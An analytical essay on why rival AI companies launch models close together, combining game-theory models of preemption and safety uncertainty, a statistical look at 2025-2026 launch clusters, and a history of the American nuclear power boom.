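Quality starts at zero and climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. The number γ sets the speed. With γ = 1, quality is 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two. A company that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × q(t) × (its share of the market)

The factor e^(−rt) makes later money worth less. With r = 0.2, a pound a year from now is worth about 82p today. (The time unit need not be a year, but it helps to have one in mind.)

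A company with no rival has the whole market and only needs to weigh quality against delay. At time t, waiting a little longer adds quality at the rate e^(−t), while the delay costs 20 per cent a year of what the product is already worth. The company should stop waiting when the two are equal:

e^(−t) = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−t))

This gives e^(−t) = 1/6, or t = 1.79. Quality is then 0.83, and the payoff is 0.70 × 0.83 = 0.58.

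Now the company has an identical rival. Whichever releases first gets a share α of the market, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, each gets half. We assume α = 0.6.

The game is easiest to solve from the end. Once one company has released, the other can no longer gain by hurrying to be first. It faces the lone company's problem with a smaller market, so it releases at 1.79 and earns 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23. A company can always earn this 0.23 by letting its rival go first, so it will go first only if doing so earns at least as much.

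| Date t | Release first | Let the rival go first, then follow at the best time | Release together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 1.79 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Each company would most like to be first at t = 1.79 and earn 0.35. But if one plans to do that, its rival can release a day earlier and take the 60 per cent share. Knowing this, the company plans to release two days earlier, and the planned dates keep moving earlier until t = 0.57, when going first and following both earn 0.23. Before then, the product is so poor that a company would rather let its rival go first.

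The first launch therefore comes in less than a third of the time a lone company would take, with a product about half as good (quality 0.43 instead of 0.83). The race also removes any extra profit from going first. The first company gets 60 per cent of the market, but the extra share only just makes up for releasing an unfinished product. Economists call this rent equalisation.

A larger first-mover advantage makes the rush worse. If α = 0.8, the follower gets only 20 per cent of the market and earns 0.12, so a company will release a much worse product to be first. The first release then comes at about t = 0.16, when quality is 0.15.

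This result depends on the companies being able to react to each other. Hoppe contrasts Fudenberg and Tirole's game with an earlier one by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which each company commits to its date in advance. One company still goes first, but it keeps its higher profit because its rival cannot respond by moving its own date earlier.

### Why a two-company race does not produce a cluster

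Qi concludes that both companies release at the early date, and cites a burst of AI launches in November 2025 as confirmation. The payoffs do not support that conclusion. If both companies release at t = 0.57, each gets a payoff of 0.19, but a company that sees its rival launch then can get 0.23 by continuing to work on its own product and releasing it at t = 1.79.

Qi's equation for the early date assumes that the follower waits. In the paper's version with one fast and one slow developer, the slower one also waits, until the date that would be best if it were launching alone. The statement that both release together therefore seems to be a mistake, and the launches in this game are 1.2 years apart.

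The older literature agrees. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, summarise the 1985 result as one company adopting early while the other waits and enters later. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, works out how two identical companies can avoid colliding. Suppose they can act only at fixed moments, such as once a day, and each decides at random whether to go. In the equilibrium, each releases at a given moment with a probability that approaches

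p = (L − F) / (L − M)

as the moments get closer together. L is the payoff from going first, F from following and M from releasing together. At t = 0.57, L equals F, so p is zero and a tie practically never happens. One of the two goes first, each with an equal chance.

If both companies reached t = 0.7 without releasing, p would be about 68 per cent, and they would tie about half the time. In a tie, each would earn 0.22, less than a follower earns. Two companies that misjudge each other can therefore launch together by accident.

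Fudenberg and Tirole found that companies sometimes choose to adopt a technology together, but only late and when there is little to gain from going first. In their model, a company profits from being first only until its rival adopts. Late in the model, a rival would follow at once, so neither company gains by jumping ahead, and both can wait for a good date.

That escape is not available in Qi's version, because a company that releases an hour before its rival gets the same 60 per cent as one that releases a year before. Whatever joint date the two companies plan, each can gain by releasing an hour earlier. This is the least realistic part of Qi's model, because a phone that goes on sale at nine in the morning does not win many loyal customers before a competing phone goes on sale at ten.

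If α is one half, going first brings no advantage, so each company picks the date that suits it. Two identical companies both pick 1.79 years and launch on the same day without racing. With a first-mover advantage, they launch at different times, and the gap grows with the advantage, reaching 1.6 years when α = 0.8. In this theory, then, a simple two-company race does not explain same-day launches.

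### Changes to the game that do produce clusters

A shared earliest release date can be enough to make rivals launch together. Suppose neither company can release before t = 1, because both need a chip that ships on that day. Without this constraint, the race should have started well before then. By t = 1, a follower is no longer better off waiting, since a company that lets its rival go first earns 0.23 and one that releases on the same day earns 0.26. Both therefore release as soon as the chip arrives, well before the t = 1.79 that either would choose alone. With these numbers, the same happens for any shared earliest date after about t = 0.79. The companies launch on the same day because they need the same chip, and competition keeps them from using the extra months to improve their products.

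Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that adding a third company can also lead rivals to launch at the same time. In their model, each company pays a one-off cost to enter a market, and that cost falls over time. Each company then earns a yearly profit that shrinks as others enter. In one example, a company alone in the market earns 440 a year, two companies earn 300 each, and three earn 150 each.

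The last company to enter has no rivals left to race, so it picks the date that suits it best, about t = 15.9 in the model. The other companies know this, and they race to be second because the second entrant earns 300 a year for several years before the third arrives. That race brings the second entry forward to about t = 11.0. To have the market to itself for a while, a company would have to enter even earlier, at a higher cost. But even a company guaranteed 440 a year forever would not want to enter before 11.4. So no company finds it worthwhile to enter alone, and two enter together at 11.0.

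If two companies earn 240 each instead of 300, second place is less attractive, so the race for it ends later, at about 12.4. Entering early to be alone then becomes worthwhile, and the three companies enter at 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9. Clusters form when an extra competitor reduces the others' profits only slightly, or in the paper's words, when "the flow profits from consecutive investments are sufficiently close". So if a race caused a particular cluster, the cluster is evidence that having the market to oneself for a while was not worth much. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler suggest using clusters this way to estimate how much profit a company loses when a rival arrives.

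In the main model, the last company always enters alone. The model excludes accidental ties by assumption, so all clusters come from the race itself.

Companies can also end up launching together when a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. A maker of electric cars, for instance, might welcome a competitor's launch if both cars use the same chargers. *Networks, options and preemptions* studies a technology that is worth more to each company when others adopt it too, but that also rewards whoever goes first. The paper finds that either one company rushes to adopt before its rival or both adopt at the same time, which happens less often than would be best for them jointly.

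The advantages of coming second can also remove the race to launch first. In some of the models that Smirnov and Wait discuss, the follower earns more than the leader, for instance because its product has had longer to improve. Each company would then rather wait for the other to launch than preempt it.

### When nobody knows whether the product is safe

Qi's model treats safety as a part of quality that improves over time at a known rate. In practice, a company usually does not know whether its product is dangerous. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models that uncertainty.

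The model has two companies and two periods, early and late. Each product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns money, but an unsafe one causes a disaster, and the company pays a liability L, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else.

A company can learn about its product in two ways. If it launches early, everyone finds out by the end of the early period whether the product is safe, and the company withdraws it if it is not. If the company waits, it runs a beta test (a trial before public release), which never condemns a safe product but catches an unsafe one with probability β. After a clean test, the chance that the product is unsafe falls to

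λ(1 − β) / (1 − βλ)

With λ = 25 per cent and β = 75 per cent, it falls to about 8 per cent.

Two more numbers describe the competition. The first-mover advantage, k, is the share of the late market that a company keeps if it launches early and its rival joins late. It is more than half. The correlation, ρ, measures how alike the two products' risks are, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the products are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues include it because many AI systems use similar methods and can share the same faults.

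The following example applies their formulas. The market is worth 100 in each period, a disaster costs 500 in liability, and the products have a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. Tests are perfect, the two products share exactly the same risk, and a company that launches early alone keeps 70 per cent of the late market. Each cell lists Company A's expected profit first.

| | B launches early | B waits |
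|---|---|---|
| **A launches early** | 30, 30 | 36, 24 |
| **A waits** | 24, 36 | 40, 40 |

If both companies wait, they test their products, and 80 per cent of the time they both launch late and earn 50 each, an average of 40. If both launch early, each earns 50 in both periods when the products are safe, an average of 80. When the products are unsafe, each loses 250, which lowers the average by 50 to 30.

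A company that launches early alone earns 100 and then 70 from the late market if its product is safe, which is worth 136 on average. If the product is unsafe, it pays the full 500, an average cost of 100, so its expected profit is 36. The company that waits gets 30 per cent of the late market if the products are safe, which is worth 24 on average.

Two outcomes are stable: both companies wait, or both launch. If both wait, each gets 40, and a company that launched alone would get 36. If both launch, each gets 30, and a company that held back alone would get 24. Choi and colleagues call this second outcome a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Both companies would be better off if both waited, but neither can bring that about by itself.

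Each company's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. In this example, a company should launch early if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do so. A credible rumour can therefore set off two premature launches, even if both companies had intended to wait and the rumour was false when it started.

A larger or smaller first-mover advantage can remove the ambiguity. If a company that launches early alone keeps 90 per cent of the late market, it earns 52 and its rival earns 8. Each company then does better to launch early whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both waited, as in an ordinary race to the bottom. If the early company keeps only 60 per cent, it earns 28 and its rival earns 32, and each does better to wait whatever the other does.

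Companies are more likely to race to launch when their products are similar. If the two products' risks are unrelated, there is a fair chance that only one company will have a safe product, and it will have the later market to itself whether or not it launched early. If the products are alike, a company with a safe product can expect its rival to have one too, so a head start becomes valuable.

But the model can also produce too few early launches. This happens, for example, if the liability and the 70 per cent share stay the same, but the chance of an unsafe product rises to 25 per cent and tests catch only 75 per cent of unsafe products. Launching early is then a useful experiment, because it reveals a danger that a test might miss. Two companies that launch early earn 12.5 each, and two that wait earn about 10 each. If only one launches early, it earns 2.5, while its rival learns at no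 cost whether its own identical product is safe and earns 22.5. Each company is better off waiting whatever the other does, so neither launches early, and both earn less than if they had both done so.

"Too few" here means too few to maximize the companies' joint profits. People who would suffer from a disaster have different interests, and Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither company to launch early. The exception is when the late period matters much more than the early one, because then it is worth giving up a lot to learn which products are safe.

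Choi and colleagues also trace how the outcome changes as risk rises, setting the liability equal to one period's profit and weighing both periods equally. If the early company keeps 70 per cent of the late market, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance of an unsafe product is between 50 and about 58 per cent. From there to about 73 per cent, there can be too few launches. Above that, no company launches early, which is the right outcome. These risks are very high because companies that face little liability will tolerate far more danger. With a liability five times as large, as in the examples above, races and missed launches both appear at 20 to 25 per cent.

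In this model a strong first-mover advantage brings launches together, while in Qi's it drives them apart. The results differ because no company in this model can launch before the early period, as in the case of the chip that ships on a known day. Which model fits better depends on whether a company that wants to be first can launch sooner or has to wait for something its rival is also waiting for.

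The companies in the table also launch together, in the late period, if both wait and their tests come back clean. Someone who saw only the dates would record a cluster, just as if both had rushed. Launches are staggered only when one company goes early and the other waits. Two periods are too coarse to show differences of days or weeks, but even with finer periods the dates would not reliably separate careful companies from rushed ones, since careful companies that start together and test for equally long also finish together.

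Public statements do not distinguish the cases very well either. Whether the early company keeps 70 or 90 per cent of the late market, both companies earn more if both wait, so both could sincerely say they wish the whole industry would slow down. A company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too at 70 per cent, but would launch anyway at 90 per cent.

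## How closely do AI launches bunch together?

Companies seldom reveal what they had planned before they heard about a rival, but journalists have pieced together the plan behind the AI launch that started the current boom.

### A rumour and a two-week deadline

According to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, some OpenAI staff were building a "super-assistant" in 2022 while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI officials considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, alongside the company's next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that their rival Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

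This is about as clear a case of preemption as outsiders are likely to see, because the report describes both the earlier plan and the event that changed it. However, the report relies on the memories of a few unnamed people more than three years later, and "considered" is weaker than "decided". Two weeks was enough only because OpenAI already had a suitable language model and two teams working on ways to use it.

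The rumour was true but misleading. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, but says that it held Claude back to do safety research. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates Claude's launch to 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4 and in the month that OpenAI had first had in mind. By then Microsoft and Google had also announced chatbots, Bing and Bard. OpenAI had therefore rushed to beat a rival that took another three and a half months to launch. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a rumour can set off an early release in much the same way.

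OpenAI and Anthropic still watch the timing of each other's announcements. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to go first, but it followed a week later. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

### From "code red" to September 2026

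The table below lists the main bursts of launches since late 2025. Dates up to August come from Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common scale, except for Grok 4.1, which is missing from its list. The September dates come from the *Changelog* (2026) for a model tracker run by DemandSphere, a software company.

| Period | Launches |
|---|---|
| 13 November to 11 December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (13 November), xAI's Grok 4.1 (17), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (24), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
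| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 16 to 24 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16), Grok 4.3 Beta (17), GPT-5.5 (23), DeepSeek V4 Pro (24) |
| 8 to 24 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 (8), GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (9), Moonshot's Kimi K3 (16), Gemini 3.6 Flash (21), Claude Opus 5 (24) |
| 1 to 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 (2), GPT-6 Astra (3) |
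| 21 to 30 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 (21), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28), GPT-6.1 Sol (29), Gemini 4 Argon (30) |

The five main American companies made four launches between 13 and 24 November 2025, compared with about one expected at their average pace that year. A week later, Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of internal urgency, in a memo to staff. In *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, Jacobs (2025) describes it as a reaction to Google and Anthropic, particularly Google, whose new Gemini had beaten OpenAI's models on several benchmarks.

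GPT-5.2 followed about ten days later, but OpenAI could not have built it in response to that memo. According to the memo, a new reasoning model was due the following week and had already beaten Gemini in internal tests. OpenAI may have brought the release date forward, though. The "code red" was mostly about making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. To free up staff, Altman postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, so pressure from rivals delayed some OpenAI products and sped up others.

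On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score so far on a benchmark of command-line work. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within hours, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI counters Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which has the same date, explains how the company classified the model's abilities in biology and in improving AI itself. That work takes more than a few hours, so OpenAI may have held a finished model until a competitor launched, or the two companies may have chosen the same day by coincidence.

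The April burst was slower. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got it immediately, but developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait until OpenAI finished extra cybersecurity protections. Either a company rushing to answer a rival or a careful one widening access step by step might launch this way.

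In July, Claude Opus 5 came out eight days after Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and overtook it on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The timing strengthens the case for a deliberate reply, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions speculation that American companies keep trained models in reserve to answer rivals' launches, though it adds that no public evidence confirms this. But Anthropic did not need a new model to be ahead of Moonshot on Epoch AI's scale, where Kimi K3 scored 157 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162 a month earlier. Anthropic may still have wanted a cheaper model, or Opus 5 may just have been due for release.

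The 9 July coincidence is even harder to interpret because the public date of GPT-5.6 depended partly on the American government. Meta could have chosen to launch on the same day, but OpenAI was not entirely free to choose its date.

The launches of 22 September attracted attention because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown days before. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, remarked that the companies were supposed to be slowing down. Both launches mainly offered lower prices, though. According to DemandSphere's figures, Opus 5.5 cost a fifth less than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol cost about half as much as its predecessor. OpenAI's largest model of the month was GPT-6 Astra. Sol did worse than the model it replaced on some tests of programming and computer use.

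Price is also the part of a launch that a company can change at the last minute, because a price cut takes only an announcement, while training a model takes months. Two companies that happen to launch on the same day can therefore still compete on price that morning.

### How many launches there are

Whether these bursts are surprising depends on how many launches there are in a normal year, and people who count them disagree widely.

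| Count | What it includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Public language models from ten developers | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 by 31 July |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 by 16 July |
| Epoch AI's list | Scored models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, with models released together counted once | 10 | 23 | 33 | 26 by 13 August |

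The largest counts come from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report that tallies the entries in the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, a public list of language models. The list leaves out image, audio and video models, research versions, and models that outsiders have adapted. It still includes many minor models, and OpenAI alone accounts for 63 of its 223 entries since 2018.

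Segreto puts the average gap between flagship launches at 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026, and attributes most of the drop to more companies joining in. The added companies explain why launches look almost daily overall, though no single company launches nearly that often. They explain less of the recent speed-up, because the two leaders' own gaps shrank about as fast as the overall gap. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35.

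Those two companies may be unusual. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted only major new versions and found that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were either not speeding up or not doing so steadily. One explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI use their own coding tools to build the next model. SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a decision to release smaller improvements would look the same on its chart.

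All of these counts contain mistakes or judgement calls. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both wrote in the summer of 2026 that Meta had not released a frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. DemandSphere decided in September to list restricted versions of a model separately, which raised its total without any new launches.

Launch dates vary by source and by what counts as a launch, and a one-day difference can change whether two launches count as same-day. Epoch AI dates DeepSeek's V3 model to 26 December 2024, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of how share prices move around 65 AI releases, dates it to 27 December. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 in April 2025, when developers could first build on it, though xAI's own users had it in February.

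### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Between 31 March 2025 and 9 June 2026, ten models held first place in turn, each for 16 to 61 days, with an average of about six weeks. Claude Fable 5 then led until at least mid-August. By 16 September, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

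The leading model changes more often than the leading company. OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025, lost it to Google for 23 days, and then held it again for six months. During OpenAI's two periods in first place, most of the models that replaced an OpenAI model at the top were also OpenAI's. Some leads were also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and the margin of error on its score is about 2 points either way.

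Keenable used a different index, on which the average gap between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The leading company also depends on the measure. The company Arena runs a leaderboard based on public votes for the better of two anonymous answers. Six companies have held first place there since 2023, according to Midgard Finance's *AI Model Tracker*. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had the top seven places and OpenAI's best model was eighteenth, even though OpenAI was close behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. Because rankings differ this much, a company that wants to announce a record can usually find a leaderboard on which it holds one.

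Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". Suppose a company's technology improves steadily by 12 points a year. The company releases one model in 2024, on 1 January, and then one on the first of every month in 2025. At the end of 2024, its best public model is the one from 1 January. At the end of 2025, it is the one from 1 December, which came 23 months later and is 23 points better. The best public model has therefore improved by 23 points during 2025, while the technology improved by 12.

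To correct for frequent launches, Epoch AI joined each record-holder to the next with a straight line, as if the improvement had arrived a little every day. It still found that progress on three of its four measures has been two to three times as fast since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth measure showed no change. Frequent launches therefore did not create the speed-up on the other three.

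Frequent releases can make progress look slower. GPT-5 disappointed some people in August 2025 because it was only slightly better than the models just before it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes this mainly to the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and points out that GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been of GPT-3.

### Could the shared dates be chance?

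If launches fall at random, any two have a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a date. Twenty launches in a year make 190 pairs, which should produce about one match every two years. Eighty-four launches make 3,486 pairs, which should produce nine or ten matches a year, on about eight different days because some days get three launches. Someone who counts every model should therefore expect a same-day launch every six or seven weeks, even if companies ignore each other's launches.

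Epoch AI's list allows a more careful test of launches by the five American companies. Models released together count as one launch, and pairs of launches from the same company are excluded because they can't show companies racing each other. The test uses only working days, because just one of the 59 launches since the start of 2025 fell on a weekend. A stricter version includes only launches in which a company beat its own previous best score on Epoch AI's index.

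| Launches counted | Period | Number | Same-day pairs expected by chance | Same-day pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2025 | 33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| All | 1 January to 13 August 2026 | 26 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Company's best so far | 2025 | 18 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company's best so far | 1 January to 13 August 2026 | 15 | 0.6 | 1 |

Under the strict rule, the only same-day pair was on 5 February 2026. The looser rule adds pairs on 5 August 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's open-weight models), 17 February 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20) and 9 July. Companies favour Tuesdays and Thursdays, when 38 of the 59 launches took place. Allowing for that raises the number of same-day pairs expected by chance under the looser rule from about 3.2 to 4, the number observed.

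So same-day launches up to mid-August 2026 are about as common as we would expect by chance. But this is a weak test, because if OpenAI had deliberately matched Anthropic's date once in those 19 months, the total would have risen by only one, and nobody could distinguish that from luck.

Rivals may also respond to each other within days instead of hours. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases a model, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. After four of Anthropic's 13 launches in the period, OpenAI launched something the same day or within the next seven days. OpenAI launches so often that chance alone would produce two or three such cases. Anthropic followed within a week after two of OpenAI's 16 launches, and chance would again produce two or three.

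The launches in September 2026 are harder to attribute to chance. By DemandSphere's dates, the same five companies made ten launches that month, against an average of three and a half per 30 days earlier in the year. At the earlier pace, a month that busy would occur about once in 300 months. If Epoch AI's list omitted a third of the earlier launches, it would occur about once in 25 months, which is still unusual. With ten launches in the month, the two same-day pairs (Google and Meta on 2 September, Anthropic and OpenAI on 22 September) are again about what chance would produce.

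The first three days of the month stand out even more. If each company had kept to its own earlier pace and ignored the others, four of the five would launch within three working days about once a decade. That estimate should be discounted somewhat, because the burst was singled out for looking remarkable and the underlying pace may also have risen. Still, the evidence for bunching over days and weeks is stronger than the evidence for the same-day duels that make headlines.

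### Technique, reply or calendar

The clearest example of launches bunching because companies used the same technique came in early 2025. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024. On Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January 2025, a Google reasoning model on 21 January and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. R1 and Google's model came out too close together for either to have been built in response to the other, but both companies had known for four months that the approach worked. Reuters reports that around late 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success.

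The calendar also brings launch dates closer together, even if no company reacts to another. Epoch AI's list has no launches from the five American companies between 18 December and 20 January in either of the last two winters, so their launches fall in the remaining eleven months. Google has released Gemini models around its annual developer conference in May three years running.

Evidence that AI companies react to their rivals comes almost entirely from leaks. Staff accounts show that a rumour changed ChatGPT's launch date, and the "code red" memo shows that Google's success changed OpenAI's priorities. No comparable leak covers the launches of 5 February or 22 September 2026, and the public evidence for both days fits a planned reply and a coincidence equally well.

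OpenAI's and Anthropic's September launches and price cuts could also have coincided without either company responding to the other. The Straits Times reports that both briefly paused work on new systems after the security breaches of July, and those pauses alone could have brought their next models out together. Both were under pressure from cheap Chinese models, which could have led each to cut prices that month independently. Anthropic was also a few weeks from its expected stock-market debut.

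Knowing when a company finished a model would help separate these explanations, but companies rarely give that date. Anthropic came close with Claude Mythos Preview by disclosing the day its staff got an early version.

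## What happened when earlier risky technologies boomed?

The AI boom is still going on, but investigators and historians have had much longer to study the records of older ones. Three booms in the United States involved technologies that could kill people: nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s, gene therapy in the 1990s, and self-driving cars from about 2015. Useful questions about each are what set off the enthusiasm, how quickly rivals followed, what safety checks existed, and what ended or slowed the boom.

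### Nuclear power

By the early 1960s American companies could make electricity with nuclear reactors, but not cheaply. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency that both promoted and regulated the technology, had helped pay for a series of small plants. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that people in industry and government generally expected reactors to remain uncompetitive with coal until the 1970s.

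A low price changed utilities' minds about nuclear power. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The buyer would only have to turn a key to start it, so people called this a "turnkey" contract. The price was about $130 per kilowatt of capacity, low enough to beat coal at that site. Two plants that General Electric's rival Westinghouse had sold shortly before cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt, even after a government subsidy.

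General Electric had won no orders since 1961 and had not found a cheaper way to build reactors. It took on Oyster Creek expecting to lose money, in the hope of stimulating the market. In one account that Montgomery and Quirk discuss, its engineers thought they could break even over three such plants, because each would teach them how to build the next more cheaply.

The AEC's chairman told President Johnson that Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough". Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the country's largest power companies, disagreed, telling Congress's atomic energy committee that the price reflected the contest between the two manufacturers and was based on extrapolation, not experience. Sporn was right, but buyers could see only General Electric's price, not its costs. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argue in *Light Water* that the industry took the early sales as "proof of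 the reality of commercial nuclear power", and the Texas Observer, which quoted the book in 1979, wrote that the hype had "worked".

Westinghouse matched General Electric's fixed-price offer, and the two companies sold 12 turnkey plants in the three years after Oyster Creek. Other counts give 13 or 14, depending on which contracts they include. Montgomery and Quirk compare the $1.25 billion price of 13 plants with an estimated building cost of $2.33 billion, which implies a combined loss of about $1.1 billion. They call such figures educated guesses. General Electric stopped offering fixed prices in June 1966, and Westinghouse soon did the same.

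Orders kept rising even though buyers now carried the risk of higher costs. The table groups the yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | 11 | 0 |
| 1966–68 | 65 | 0 |
| 1969–71 | 44 | 0 |
| 1972–74 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |

The turnkey offers help to explain the first wave of orders, in 1966–68. The larger wave of 1972–74 came years after those offers ended, when buyers already knew that reactors were costing more than expected. Montgomery and Quirk attribute the later wave largely to coal, which was also getting more expensive and faced new rules on air pollution. Rivalry between manufacturers may therefore start a boom that other causes sustain.

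#### Bigger reactors before anyone had run the small ones

Manufacturers promised that larger reactors would produce cheaper electricity. Designs jumped from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts, while engineers had run only units of about 200 megawatts or less. In the six years between the Oyster Creek order and the plant's first commercial power in 1969, the AEC allowed construction of 38 larger reactors, 28 of them in the 800 to 1,100 megawatt range. A longer history of the period by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, calls this practice "design by extrapolation". Manufacturers had used it for coal plants since the early 1950s, apparently with success, so it did not look reckless at the time.

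The trouble was the long delay between ordering a reactor and seeing the results. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Innovation Pathway Study* that companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of new reactors, equivalent to about 70 very large units, by the time the first full-scale plants came into service. If those first plants had revealed a basic flaw, the industry would have had to correct it in dozens of others. About half of the power companies that invested in reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they learned to a second.

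#### A regulator with too much to do

A company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required only "reasonable assurance" of safety for the first permit, and let unresolved questions wait until construction was under way. In 1956 its outside advisers warned that they lacked the information to judge whether Fermi 1, an advanced reactor planned near Detroit, would endanger the public. The AEC voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company answer the advisers' questions before starting the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC's chairman had already announced that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966 but released little radiation.

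The government also reduced what a company would have to pay after a disaster. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless it got more protection, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped the owners' liability. The act ensured that victims would receive some compensation, but it also lowered the cost of an accident to the companies best placed to prevent one. In the model by Choi and colleagues, lower liability makes companies accept more danger.

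As the orders arrived, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970 while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent, according to a short history by the NRC. The caseload per employee therefore more than quadrupled. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Power companies complained, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

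The larger reactors also weakened a safeguard. Engineers had trusted the containment building around every reactor to hold in the radiation even if the fuel melted, but a task force reported in 1967 that in a big reactor the molten fuel might break through. Safety now depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on the emergency cooling system that would flood the reactor if a pipe broke. The AEC had little experimental evidence that this system worked, and it had moved money from the relevant tests to a more advanced type of reactor despite its safety staff's complaints.

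Engineers in Idaho finally tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971, using an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But American companies had ordered 95 reactors in the preceding six years. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it while it drew up interim rules. When the news came out, the commission had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

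#### Why the orders stopped

Nuclear plants ordered in 1966 cost about twice the first estimate, and those ordered in 1968 about three times. Montgomery and Quirk blame shortages of parts, labour and licensing staff for most of the increase before 1970, and new environmental and safety requirements for most of it afterwards. In July 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh all the environmental effects of each plant, and by October 1972 about 48 plants had suffered delays. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly, so companies needed fewer new power plants of any kind.

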